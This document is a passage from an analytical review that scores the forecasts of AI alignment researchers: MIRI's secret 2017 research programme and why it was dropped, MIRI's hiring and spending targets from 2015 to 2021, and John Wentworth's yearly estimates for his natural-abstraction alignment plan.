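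Outsiders could hope to see one result. While working on the new directions, Soares had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, which concerns an agent's trust in its successors. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". In its fundraising post that year, MIRI (2018) called several of its recent public results relatively small compared with this paper and one other. In May 2019 the paper was still forthcoming, and it is not among the write-ups MIRI highlighted for 2019 or 2020. Its publication would have given only indirect evidence about the programme, because the tiling problem came from MIRI's older agenda.

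### The case for nondisclosure

In the same post, Soares announced a policy that MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so. The policy covered most of MIRI's research, including much of its work outside the 2017 programme.

Part of the argument was about the risk of helping people build dangerous AI. Soares compared two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound in place of a single rounded number, which shows how large the rounding error could be but does not make computers any faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, it should spread them widely. Knowing probability theory does not enable anyone to build a program that recognizes cats, but the theory was central to how researchers discovered machine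 learning. If MIRI's insights were more like probability theory, they might help people build dangerous AI years later. Nobody could tell in advance which kind they were.

This risk would matter less if AGI were close, because new theory would have little time to influence how anyone built it and MIRI's work would matter mainly if it applied directly to existing methods. Soares did not want to rely on AGI being close. People at MIRI disagreed about how soon it would come, and he wanted a policy that was also safe if it took a long time.

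The policy was also meant to help the researchers think. Soares reported that he and others had been flinching away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone knew nothing would get out, people said they thought more freely and their brainstorming went further. They could leave the question of whether an insight was safe to publish until after they had had it.

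Finally, Soares doubted that outsiders would lose much. He compared MIRI's current research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered much about electromagnetism but could not express it in a compact theory. Most scientists were better off waiting for James Clerk Maxwell's equations. Soares had also met many people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why it was doing the research.

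He also listed substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, would get less feedback from outside scientists, and would give donors less to judge it by. He planned to work hard on the recruitment problem but did not expect to reduce most of the other drawbacks.

The evidence about free thinking, which came from the researchers' own impressions, is the weakest part of this case. Uninhibited conversation may produce more ideas without producing better ones. Privacy could also have let bad ideas survive, since scientists elsewhere might have spotted mistakes that the researchers missed. Soares forecast that the policy would significantly speed up research overall. That forecast cannot be scored because nobody knows how fast the programme would have moved in public, but there was little sign of a speed-up over the next two years.

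### Two reports in 2019

In its May 2019 report, MIRI wrote that progress in 2018 had been steady and "in line with our high expectations", although significantly slower than it would have liked. These claims are compatible, since MIRI could have expected that pace and still wanted a faster one. It attributed the slowness partly to the usual difficulties of developing software. Outsiders could check very little of this beyond the number of new staff.

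Seven months later, in its December fundraising post, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying that 2019 had been "slower than expected" and that he had been disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusions. He had thought exciting results would come sooner.

He still reported steady progress and described what it felt like. Researchers would stare for hours at something they could not do, then realize they had been thinking about it wrongly. They might notice that three seemingly unrelated problems all required order theory, the mathematics of how things can rank above or below one another. Separate pieces of theory then turned out to be the same, and the theory as a whole became simpler.

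Soares expected this to lead "reasonably soon" to exciting results on the central obstacles to alignment. In line with this, MIRI planned to keep hiring at a similar rate and asked donors for another $1 million. It also warned that research of this kind can go years between sizeable results. That is true of much basic research, but it means that a disappointing year need not count against the programme, so donors have no way to tell when to stop believing in it.

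### The decision to stop

In December 2020, MIRI (2020) reported limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main work. Some staff were leaving for other jobs, some were trying to rescue parts of the programme, and others were moving on to new experiments.

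The programme therefore counts as dropped, and the forecast of exciting results "reasonably soon" counts as missed. The forecast had no exact date, but within a year Soares had lost the hope it was based on.

He was unsure why the project had failed and named three possible causes.

- Execution: the idea may have been sound and MIRI may have carried it out badly.
- Difficulty: the problem may have been too hard, even for a team that made no serious mistakes.
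- Theory: the ideas behind the programme may have been wrong.

The differences matter to anyone who might try again. If MIRI executed the plan badly, a better team could succeed with much the same plan. If the problem is very hard, a better team would also need more time or more people. If the theory was wrong, more effort would be wasted. Soares and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory, and some of them thought that finding and correcting mistakes in MIRI's approach might save the projects. That suggests they took poor execution seriously as an explanation.

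MIRI's account of its working conditions in 2020 is weak evidence for the same conclusion. During the pandemic, many of its researchers had moved to quieter places, where they lived and worked together. MIRI wrote that this had shortened the time it took to learn whether something worked, and that researchers were putting more effort into experiments that could change their minds. It described the move away from the 2017 programme as the biggest resulting change of course. If the new routine helped MIRI see within a year that it should stop, the old one was probably too slow at testing the programme.

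Soares also said that part of the reason for losing hope was that the work was moving too slowly, given how far off he thought AGI might be and how hard he thought alignment was. If a programme needed 20 more years at its current pace, for example, a researcher who expected AGI in 40 years would have good reason to continue, but one who expected it in 10 should probably try something else, even a long shot. "Largely failed" therefore does not mean that MIRI had shown the idea to be unworkable. Soares did not estimate how many more years the programme needed or when AGI would arrive, so readers cannot tell how much of the decision was due to slow research and how much to his view of AGI.

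The same deadline had also been a reason to start the programme. In 2018 Soares argued that MIRI had to hurry, and used this to justify hiring rapidly and spending less time explaining the work to others. Starting a risky project because time is short is consistent with abandoning it for the same reason. But the argument would have been easier to assess if MIRI had said in 2018 how much progress it needed, and by when, to make the programme worth continuing.

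MIRI continued its research on agent foundations, which had run alongside the programme from the beginning. In the 2020 update, it named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up a situation. The other was infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed to describe reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses a reasoner can consider. Some readers nevertheless took the update to mean that MIRI was giving up on its approach to agent foundations, and a MIRI employee corrected them.

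The new work was easy to confuse with MIRI's mathematics of agents. Soares wrote in 2018 that people who were not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either, because both were attempts at deconfusion. The new work's failure is therefore some evidence about MIRI's general approach, but weaker evidence about the mathematics of agents, which did not depend on MIRI building new software foundations for AI.

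### Whether outsiders could score the programme

The best-documented objections to the secrecy came from Larks, who had donated to MIRI for many years and writes on the forums where its supporters discuss its work. *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* continued a series of yearly reviews that Larks began in 2016 to help donors choose between AI safety organizations.

A month after Soares announced the policy, Larks called it very awkward to deal with. Some safety research might need to be secret, and donors should not push researchers into publishing something dangerous. But an organization might also keep quiet because it had nothing worth publishing, because it enjoyed believing that it had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something wrong. Donors could not tell these cases apart. Hiding the best work could also make the field look unproductive to people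 considering joining it.

A year later Larks decided not to donate to MIRI, mainly because of the lack of disclosure, and added that its budget was already quite large. By then Soares had publicly described 2019 as slower than expected. Larks gave that little weight, reasoning that differences in how well organizations say they are doing come mostly from how keen they are to sell themselves.

That is a good reason not to compare MIRI's self-assessment with another group's, but a weaker reason to ignore a change in MIRI's own reports, because an organization's eagerness to promote itself is unlikely to change much in seven months. MIRI was also fundraising in December 2019, which gave it a motive to sound optimistic. The change from "in line with our high expectations" to "slower than expected" was, in hindsight, the best public warning that the programme was in trouble.

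Defenders of MIRI made a similar point at the time. One reader of the review saw a somewhat negative report as a sign of honesty, and without it would have worried about learning years later that MIRI had privately come to see the research as doomed. The reader also doubted that openness had ever brought much scrutiny, since most academics had taken no interest in MIRI's published work. Another commenter, whose research MIRI funded, accepted that donors could fairly judge organizations by their public output alone but denied that keeping some results private should rule an organization out.

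The claim about scrutiny is only partly right. Few people had checked MIRI's public work without being asked, but Open Philanthropy's reviews had been easy to arrange because the work was published.

Private work can also be reviewed. Larks suggested that major donors could read the secret research and vouch for it to smaller ones. Open Philanthropy had already done something close to this with logical induction before MIRI published it. Soares's policy allowed sharing findings with selected groups. A confidential review of the 2017 programme, with a public overall verdict, would have answered much of the donors' complaint at little risk.

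So the charge that the programme was unscorable is only partly right. Outsiders can believe MIRI's report that it failed, though with the research kept secret they would have had little reason to believe a report of great success. The secrecy also left them unable to judge between Soares's three causes, so a researcher who wants to try something similar knows that MIRI's attempt did not work but not which mistakes to avoid.

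### What MIRI did next

In December 2020 MIRI was still looking for a new strategy. It listed three possibilities, which it might combine:

- It could become a home for a range of different approaches to alignment, whose researchers would exchange ideas.
- It could explore for a while and then commit to an entirely new approach, if it found one with a real chance of making AGI go well.
- It could carry ideas from the 2017 programme into its future plans in a different form.

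MIRI said only that it "may" do these things, so the list cannot be scored as a forecast. It is still useful as a record of what MIRI thought likely. All three possibilities appeared in a discussion of research strategy, and none mentioned government policy or public persuasion.

In January 2024, however, Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree internationally to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans. It would continue to support a range of research, but it had become more pessimistic about alignment research succeeding in time unless policy delayed the arrival of such AI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for a halt. That December, MIRI held its first fundraiser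 in six years.

The second possibility comes closest to this, if "an entirely new approach" can include trying to stop AGI from being built for now. The first survived in reduced form, as a range of research projects that were no longer MIRI's main work. The third is nearly impossible to check because MIRI kept the technical details of the 2017 programme private, so outsiders would struggle to recognize its ideas if they turned up again.

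In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI was aiming only at research progress and was not trying to influence the wider field. He thought other groups were already doing plenty of outreach, and that ideas spread easily once researchers had made them clear. By 2024 MIRI wanted to persuade governments and the public first, so that researchers would have more time to work out the ideas.

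## Targets for hiring, spending and publication: MIRI, 2015 to 2021

MIRI kept most of its later research private, but it still published how many people it hoped to hire and how much it expected to spend. Outsiders can check the spending forecasts best, because US nonprofits must report their yearly spending to the tax authorities.

In the table below, a spending forecast counts as met if actual spending fell within the forecast range, or within 10 per cent of the forecast if it was a single figure.

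| Date stated | Target or forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 | About ten core researchers, no date | About 11 research staff by December 2017, including engineers | Met, on the wider count |
| Mid-2015 | One or two full-time type theorists | Postponed in March 2017, with no later sign of the hire | Missed |
| January 2016 | Income of close to $2M a year by mid-2017 | $2.29M in 2016, $5.85M in 2017 | Met |
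| September 2016 | $750,000 from the autumn fundraiser | $595,947 | Partly met |
| March 2017 | Ten research fellows within three to four months | Probably nine or fewer that December | Probably missed |
| April 2017 | Spend $2.1–2.5M in 2017 | Just under $2.1M | Missed narrowly (under) |
| April 2017 | Write-ups on four strategic topics | Two covered, two only outlined | Partly met |
| December 2017 | Around ten new research staff in two years | Eight, with a ninth due in February 2020 | Partly met |
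| December 2017 | Spend about $2.8M in 2018 | Just over $3.75M | Missed (over) |
| December 2017 | Up to $1.25M from the winter fundraiser | About double | Met |
| November 2018 | Next annual review in the first quarter of 2019 | 31 May 2019 | Missed by two months |
| Late 2018 | Spend $4.4–5.5M in 2019 | About $6M | Missed (over) |
| May 2019 | Six to eight of the ten new staff by the end of 2019 | Eight | Met |
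| December 2019 | Spend $6.4–7.4M in 2020 | $7.7M | Missed (over) |
| December 2019 | About ten more research staff by the end of 2021 | Research scaled back | Dropped |
| December 2020 | Spend $6–7.5M in 2021 | $6.8M | Met |

### Hiring

In March 2017 MIRI had seven research fellows and assistant fellows, and it expected to reach its old goal of ten within three or four months. Whether it did has to be inferred from later figures. In December 2019 MIRI wrote that it had gained eight research staff in two years and that a ninth would bring the team to 20, which implies about 11 at the end of 2017. At least two of those 11 were newly hired software engineers. MIRI seems to have passed ten by the end of 2017 only if engineers count, and it probably missed the forecast for fellows, partly because the researchers on its machine-learning agenda left that year.

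MIRI wanted type theorists to build tools for its research. Type theory is a branch of logic that underlies some programming languages and proof-checking software. In March 2017, MIRI decided to leave the post empty for at least another six months while it brought in core researchers, and an intern did some of the work in the meantime. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer with connections in type theory, joined in 2018, but MIRI hired him to pursue his own work on reliable programming languages.

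MIRI set its most ambitious staff target in December 2017, when it aimed to hire around ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers, for the programme it had just begun (MIRI, 2017). By May 2019 it had hired three and thought the most likely total by the end of the year was six to eight. Five more joined in about six months, bringing the total to eight. This is a good result for a target set two years ahead, and better evidence of foresight than the revised forecast, which MIRI made with only seven months left.

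The number of research hires depends slightly on who counts as research staff. MIRI's *September 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced that Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun had joined the team, but MIRI's review of that year lists Weinstein-Raun among its three new research staff and not Shlegeris, who did both research and outreach.

MIRI planned to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. A year into that plan, although it had hired on schedule, it gave up on most of the research programme the new hires were meant to join. MIRI (2024) described its alignment research ambitions in 2021 and 2022 as "scaled-back".

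### Spending

MIRI spent slightly less than it forecast in 2016 and 2017, and then more than it forecast for three years in a row.

MIRI's 2017 spending missed the range only slightly, and its tax filings put the figure inside it. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, ProPublica's page of data from those filings, gives expenses of $2.12 million, just above the bottom of the range. MIRI's forecasts for 2017 did not become more accurate over time. Its 2016 forecast of $2–2.2 million was right. In April 2017 it raised the forecast to $2.1–2.5 million, and in December, with a month to go, it estimated roughly $1.9 million, which was too low.

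The 2018 forecast was much further off. MIRI spent about a third more than the $2.8 million it had projected, even though it was hiring more slowly than the projection assumed. The forecast was therefore worse than the dollar gap suggests.

Unexpected donations explain most of this. When MIRI set its fundraising targets in December 2017, it left out large surprise gifts because it thought it unwise to count on them. Cryptocurrency prices were then near a peak, and MIRI later reported that cryptocurrency made up about 42 per cent of the $5.85 million it raised that year. In 2018 an anonymous Ethereum investor unexpectedly gave it another $1.02 million.

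MIRI spent much of the extra money on recruitment. It put about $170,000 more into internships and $54,000 into stipends for people retraining to work on alignment. It hosted nine research interns for an average of two and a half months and ran eight workshops for computer scientists. One workshop participant had joined MIRI full-time by the following May. MIRI also raised some salaries that had been well below market rates.

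MIRI spent roughly another $300,000 on a new office in Berkeley. The lease on the best available space had to start in November 2018, two months before MIRI could move, and the open layout needed renovation. MIRI thought it would almost certainly have ended up somewhere much worse if it had kept to the budget it first projected. It used the office for about fourteen months before moving most of its operations to more rural areas because of the pandemic.

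The 2019 overrun is harder to explain because MIRI did not itemize it. In December 2019 it wrote only that the total matched the higher end of estimates it had revised internally early that year. Donors never saw those revisions, so they don't count toward the accuracy of the published forecast. The overrun must partly reflect a higher cost per researcher than MIRI had planned. Before its change of strategy in 2017, it had meant to level off at $3–4 million a year with 13 to 17 research staff, or roughly $230,000 of total spending for each. In 2019 it spent about $6 million and ended the year with 19 research staff, or nearly $320,000 for each.

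MIRI had a better reason for missing its spending estimate in 2020 than in other years. Its point estimate was $6.8 million, made in December 2019, before anyone was budgeting for COVID-19. It later expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, and attributed most of the increase to moving staff and taking precautions against the virus. Its tax filing shows $7.72 million.

An overrun of this kind isn't necessarily worse than underspending. In 2018 MIRI went over budget because donors had given more than it expected, and it still raised about $5.1 million that year, well above what it spent. In 2017 it came in under budget because researchers had left, which was worse for the research.

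MIRI's spending fell to $6.8 million in 2021 and $5.3 million in 2022, even though it received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021, by far the most in its history. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous Ethereum investor among its largest donors for both 2018 and 2021. MIRI was still looking for a strategy in 2021, unlike in 2018, when it had a programme it wanted to expand.

### Fundraising

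MIRI's income was less predictable than its spending. Its autumn 2016 fundraiser fell about $154,000 short of its initial target, but supporters then gave around $430,000 that December, when no fundraiser was running. MIRI thought some of them had waited until the end of the year. A year later it set three targets of $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million, and raised twice the highest. The highest target would have let MIRI hire about twice as fast if recruitment went better than expected. Recruitment instead went slower than expected, though not for lack of money.

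The December 2019 fundraiser had a goal of $1 million. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* considered why supporters might have given less. Changes to US tax law had led some people to alter the size or timing of their gifts, and several donors had raised concerns, such as lacking the data to compare MIRI with other charities. Soares had warned that donors might lack this data when he announced the nondisclosure policy in 2018.

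### Publication promises

MIRI's review of 2017 appeared in November 2018, and Bourgon apologized for the delay. He had wanted to wait until he could cite the long account of the new research directions. He planned to publish the next review in the first quarter of 2019. It came out on 31 May, which was late, but by much less than the previous review.

The four strategy write-ups did less well. In April 2017 MIRI said it would explain:

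- practical goals and guidelines for AGI projects;
- why alignment is hard enough to need years of research;
- why developers need a deep understanding of how an AI system's thinking achieves its objectives;
- how to build an AGI limited to specific tasks.

By December MIRI had published two posts comparing alignment with computer security, which covered much of what it had to say about difficulty and understanding. That month's fundraising post covered the other topics only briefly, in an eight-step outline that worked backwards from a good long-run future to what researchers should do now. One step required an AGI project with tight security, trustworthy leadership and enough of a lead to spend a long time on safety. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all the conditions.

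In that post, MIRI conceded that much of its strategic thinking "hasn't yet been written up in any detail" and promised more "in the near future". The follow-up MIRI listed for 2018 was a post that made two clarifications. MIRI also made a smaller promise in April 2017, to publish accessible overviews of some of its research, and kept it at least for decision theory.

### The move that did not happen

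In December 2020 MIRI was considering leaving Berkeley. Relocations during the pandemic had made a permanent move easier, and MIRI's staff had worried for years about housing costs and local government in the Bay Area. A MIRI employee, commenting on *The Rationalist Community's Location Problem*, wrote that MIRI was seriously considering Canada or another part of the United States, but might well stay.

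In *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*, Bensinger (2021) invited public comments on the location options. The two favourites were Bellingham, in Washington State, and the area around Peekskill, north of New York City. A commenter from Open Philanthropy, speaking personally, worried that both were too far from major cities and would make it hard to hire good people. Another commenter pointed out that researchers with working partners would need a place where their partners could also find suitable jobs.

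Blake Borgeson, a MIRI board member, later announced in the same discussion that MIRI would stay in the Bay Area unless a new reason to move came up. MIRI had become less sure of its strategy after the 2020 update, and it did not want to pay for a move based on a guess about what it would look like in two or five years. It planned instead to rely less on the Berkeley office. The favoured locations had also become less appealing, partly because of Bellingham's isolation and dark winters and the high rate of Lyme disease around Peekskill.

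MIRI had said only that it was considering a move, which was not a commitment, but outsiders made forecasts that can be scored. *Grading My 2021 Predictions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 20 per cent chance each to Washington State, New England and anywhere else, which leaves 40 per cent for staying. A commenter on *Location Discussion Takeaways* was more accurate, putting the chance that MIRI would stay at more than half.

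### Whether MIRI forecast money better than research

MIRI's forecasts of research progress were off by an average of 0.9 steps on a five-point scale. Its spending forecasts for 2016 to 2021 were off by an average of about 13 per cent, measured against its tax filings and using the middle of the range where MIRI gave no single figure. Neither number can be converted into the other, because a percentage error needs a true zero and a scale from "limited" to "sizable" has none. A forecast grade can also be off by at most four steps, while spending can double or triple. In addition, MIRI graded its own research, whereas tax filings follow accounting rules.

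Compared with simple alternatives, MIRI forecast its spending well and its research poorly. For research in 2016 and 2017, repeating the previous year's grade was more accurate than MIRI's forecasts. For spending, MIRI's forecast was closer than the previous year's figure in all six years, and repeating that figure would have missed by 34 per cent on average. That figure is easy to beat when an organization is growing, but assuming that spending would grow at the previous year's rate does little better, with an average miss of 25 per cent.

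Much of the difference arises because MIRI has more control over its spending than over its research results. It decides what salaries to offer and which office to rent, and by December it has already committed to much of the next year's spending. It could also have matched its 2018 spending forecast of $2.8 million by leaving the donations in the bank. It could not have produced a breakthrough in error tolerance just by deciding to.

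## Estimates of how many years a plan needs: John Wentworth's yearly posts

John Wentworth tried to forecast how long it would take to solve the alignment problem, which was much less under his control than a budget. He published a plan in late 2021 and has posted about it every December since, most recently in 2025. Of those five posts, only the one from 2022 estimates how many years the plan would take. For the other years, readers have to rely on his odds of success, his milestones and his later accounts of what happened.

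### The plan

Wentworth thinks researchers are still too confused about what an agent is to tell whether a change to an AI system brings alignment closer. In *The Plan* he compared working in this state to trying to reach the Moon by building gliders that fly further. He listed basic questions that nobody can answer in general, such as whether a bacterium has goals or how to tell whether one agent is trying to help another.

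His fullest account is *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). It comes down to four steps:

1. Resolve the main confusions about agency and abstraction.
2. Use the resulting theory to build interpretability methods, which read what a neural network represents internally, that keep working on new networks and in new situations.
3. Look through an AI's internal concepts for one that would make a good goal.
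4. Write that concept into the part of the AI that directs its planning.

Wentworth calls the last step "retargeting the search". It depends on a capable AI containing a general-purpose search process, which can take almost any goal and look for a way to reach it. Researchers could then change the AI's goal by giving that process a new one, without altering the rest of the system. Wentworth accepts that AI systems may turn out to have no such process, but he thinks the earlier steps would still have produced very powerful interpretability.

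The second step is hard because interpretability researchers have to decide which parts of a network represent its concepts. They might choose single neurons, or directions in the network's activity, and then find that one unit responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because they chose units that were easy to measure. He wants a theory that identifies the right units and what each one stands for in the outside world.

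Wentworth expected to move faster than MIRI had on similar questions because he would be able to test his ideas on bacteria, markets and existing neural networks. He wanted to understand agents of every kind, whereas MIRI asked how to build an AI with particular guarantees. For example, MIRI treated the tiling problem as one about proofs, but Wentworth sees a thing that copies itself as the starting point for a model of evolution, which biologists can observe. This advantage is still mostly untested, because in 2023 he put tiling on a list of problems to tackle after he had understood abstraction.

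### Natural abstraction and natural latents

An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, some summaries depend mainly on the world rather than on who uses them, so different kinds of mind in the same environment will form much the same concepts. If that is true, many of an AI's internal concepts should correspond to human ones.

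*The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) argues that a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to use the same few quantities to make predictions about a box of gas. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving, so soon nobody can predict where a given molecule will be. Only quantities such as the temperature and the amount of gas remain useful for prediction.

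A natural latent is a mathematical version of such a summary. ("Latent" means that the variable is inferred rather than observed.) Let X₁ be the state of the water at one end of the bath, X₂ the state at the other end, and Λ the temperature. Λ is a natural latent if two conditions hold at least approximately:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) ≈ P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

P(Λ | X₁, X₂) ≈ P(Λ | X₁) ≈ P(Λ | X₂)

The first condition, mediation, is that once you know the temperature, studying the water at one end tells you nothing more about the water at the other. The second, redundancy, is that you can work out the temperature from either end alone. If both hold, two observers who each see only one end will still arrive at the same quantity. Redundancy fails if the hot tap is running and nobody has stirred the water, because a thermometer at one end no longer gives the temperature at the other.

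The plan needs this to work for much more than temperature. People care about trees, cars and other people, and an AI pursuing human goals has to represent those things in a way researchers can find. Wentworth eventually hopes for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures inside any trained or evolved system come to match the natural abstractions in its surroundings. Researchers could then translate between a network's concepts and a person's, because both would match the same things in the world.

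### What he expected each year

| Post | Years the plan needs | Odds of success | Next milestone | What he reported next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None published, about 8 in private | Better than 50% | Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions by mid-2022 | Missed |
| 2022 | 7 | Slightly better than in 2021, no figure | Write up a new proof and build the algorithms it implies | A better framework, natural latents |
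| 2023 | None | None | Get the theory working in an image-generating network, then make a simple product | An image editor that did not work well |
| 2024 | None | Below 50% | A further project with an image-generating network | No result from it, and a return to basic theory |
| 2025 | None | None | Find the "next foothold" in the theory | Next post due around December 2026 |

Wentworth's milestones have become harder to check. In 2021 he named a product and a date, but in 2025 he candidly wrote that he did not know what the next foothold would look like, so no one could say later that he had missed it.

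The odds are not quite comparable either. The 2021 odds were for the plan working before AGI arrived, while the 2024 odds were for "a good outcome", which could also happen without the plan. If his 2024 odds included that possibility, his odds for the plan itself had fallen further than the table shows.

### The one slip rate

In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth explained that his private estimate of eight years had allowed about three for the core theory and five for getting it to work in practice. A year had passed, and he now put the remaining time at seven years. Both estimates imply that the plan would finish around the end of 2029:

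slip rate = (2029 − 2029) ÷ (2022 − 2021) = 0

By these figures the plan is exactly on schedule, but they are weak evidence of that. Wentworth published both on the same day, so nobody could have held him to the first. He also seems to have reached the second mainly by subtracting the year that had passed. He did compare it with his progress, which he felt was on schedule or slightly ahead. But this was a gut feeling, and he had just missed the only milestone he had set a date for.

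Two of Wentworth's other figures, 10-15 years and 9-14 years, began as estimates of the time until AGI. In 2021, his median estimate for AGI was "10-15 years", which made that the time available for the plan. A year later he wrote more loosely that he had been optimistic about solving alignment in 10 to 15 years, "now 9-14". The Bayesian Conspiracy's podcast episode *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth*, dated 25 January 2023, introduced him as someone who gave better than even odds of aligning AI in 10 to 15 years. That wording is close to his own in 2022, but it presents the time available as an estimate of the time needed, which he put at seven years.

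Wentworth has given no horizon since 2022, so no later slip rate can be calculated. *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) contains the nearest substitute. That year, he and his colleague David Lorell estimated that they needed to be three to four times as productive to feel "basically on track". If that meant finishing in five years, by the end of 2029, the work would take 15 to 20 years at their current pace. If it meant finishing in about ten years, his estimate for AGI in the slower of two scenarios, the work would take 30 to 40.

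Wentworth did not give those totals himself, and he thought a speed-up of that size was plausible. He estimated that working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, so they needed another gain of similar size. Still, by 2024 he no longer thought the plan was on schedule.

Wentworth's theory work is probably also behind his three-year estimate, though he never set an exact date for finishing it. He expected theory and practice to overlap, with more of the theory early on, so most of the core should have been finished by December 2025, four years in. That month he described natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far.

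### Theorems

Wentworth has the most results to show in mathematics. One early result, which he calls the Telephone Theorem, concerns information that travels a long way through a system. Each step can lose information about the starting point but can't add any. Since the amount of information can't rise or go below zero, it must eventually level off, so whatever survives over long distances has to pass from step to step almost unchanged. This is why energy in the bath is still useful for prediction long after the details of individual collisions have stopped mattering.

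In 2022 Wentworth reported a satisfying proof of the mathematical form that natural abstractions take in Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. Natural latents improved on this the following year because they don't require an infinite system or a diagram of dependencies. They also still work when the conditions hold only approximately, as in a real bath, which is never perfectly mixed. Wentworth later called poor handling of approximation the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics.

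In 2024 he and Lorell extended the theory to Solomonoff inductors, which are idealized reasoners that consider every computable explanation of what they see. They also published a small theorem about when an agent's choices are coherent, and a model that answered Wentworth's most pressing questions about what kind of thing human values are. He does not claim that these results have changed how anyone trains an AI.

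Wentworth says large parts of the theory are missing. Natural latents can indicate that temperature, volume and the number of particles belong in a law about gases, but they don't give the law. They are of little help in working out how a mind should represent the information it keeps. No one can yet use them to work back from a latent to the details, for instance by efficiently generating a realistic patch of water from its temperature.

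Wentworth understands even less about the other half of the grand theorem, which is how a network comes to represent the structure of the world. In 2023 he thought singular learning theory had the right conceptual picture. The theory relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings and their errors. In 2025 he still considered it a probable foundation, but thought it did not answer the core question. A commenter on the 2025 post doubted that it was a foundation, because the basic theory describes a learner that weighs every possible setting of the network, while real training only explores nearby ones. A solution whose parts are useless until all of them are in place may be practically impossible to find by small steps, even if the theory favours it.

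### Tests on networks and simulations

Wentworth has always wanted practical tests, partly to stop the theory drifting away from reality. In 2022 he noted that theory was moving faster than expected and practice slower. He considered this a potential red flag, but thought the difference was still too small to worry about.

In an early test, before the series began, Wentworth took equations that biologists had fitted to how *E. coli* bacteria move towards food and looked for a simple probabilistic model in them. The calculation was extremely unstable, and he found that his definition left far too much unspecified. He concluded that "find the agent's model of the world" needs extra conditions, probably including some link between the parts of the model and the things around the agent.

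In 2022 he and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The attempt "basically did not work". He also looked for more local abstractions inside an image-generating network and reported that this worked "quite well". He had not written up either experiment at the time.

The most ambitious test began in late 2023 and lasted three to four months. He and Lorell tried to build an image editor on top of a standard image-generating network. A user would change natural latents inside the network, and if those matched human concepts, the picture would change in ways that made sense to people. They took the easiest and crudest option at every stage. They thought it probably wouldn't work but hoped to learn something from the failure. It did not work very well, they learned little, and they came to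 regard the project as a major mistake.

In the comments, a reader asked how this fitted with the success of 2022. Wentworth replied that the earlier network was a small one trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and that the two experiments had succeeded to about the same degree. In 2022 he had been satisfied if anything in the image moved in a natural way, but by 2024 he wanted to do things like move one person's head. He therefore described similar performance as working quite well the first time and not very well the second. The higher bar was reasonable, but anyone relying on the yearly summaries would have thought the method had got worse.

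The pair also spent several weeks of 2024 applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. They hoped for a simulator that would automatically select which large-scale quantities to track, which engineers currently select by hand. By December the project had produced nothing notable.

None of the five posts describes a method based on natural latents that works well on a large modern network. Wentworth still told the same reader that the difficulty of getting from theory to practice had been "pretty on-par" with his expectations since 2022. That may be true, since he had allowed five years for it, but the late-2021 forecast of working algorithms within months proved badly wrong.

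### Changes of mind

Wentworth has changed his mind about what goal to give an AI. In 2021 he wanted it to learn human values and act on them. He had mostly ignored corrigibility, which he suspected was a collection of tricks rather than a single idea. Then Yudkowsky argued to him in person, as Wentworth understood it, that if people value corrigibility, anyone who wants an AI to learn human values will have to solve the mathematics of corrigibility anyway. Wentworth looked again at MIRI's old negative results and found them unimpressive. By December 2022 he thought researchers should find out which possible goals an AI can naturally express in its own concepts, and then choose among those.

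His expectations of other researchers changed more. Much of his optimism in 2021 came from expecting alignment to become a field with agreed questions and tools within about five years. In 2022 he thought this was happening faster than expected, and he gave a 40 per cent chance that within one to two years the field would be working mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope of a shared approach, which he gave as the reason for his lower odds.

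The 40 per cent forecast does not count heavily against Wentworth, since he thought the shift probably wouldn't come that soon. The five-year forecast was more important, and he abandoned it after three years. His fallback was that by the end of 2026 he would at least have a workable approach of his own, whether or not anyone else adopted it. A year before that deadline, he was describing his main problem as "wide open".

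Wentworth had himself warned others about this kind of assumption. In the comments on *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he argued that a plan should depend only on what its author can do alone and what other people will predictably do anyway. He criticized researchers who plan for a "we" that will never follow the plan. His own plan formally passed this test because he thought he was predicting what the field would do. The prediction was wrong, and in 2024 he and Lorell began to assume that they would have to do more of the work themselves.

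### Whether the plan responds to evidence

Wentworth wrote in 2025 that his plan had not changed much over the past few years. It may have lasted through a missed milestone, a failed product and the loss of its expected allies because it is a good plan, or because he was not letting evidence affect it.

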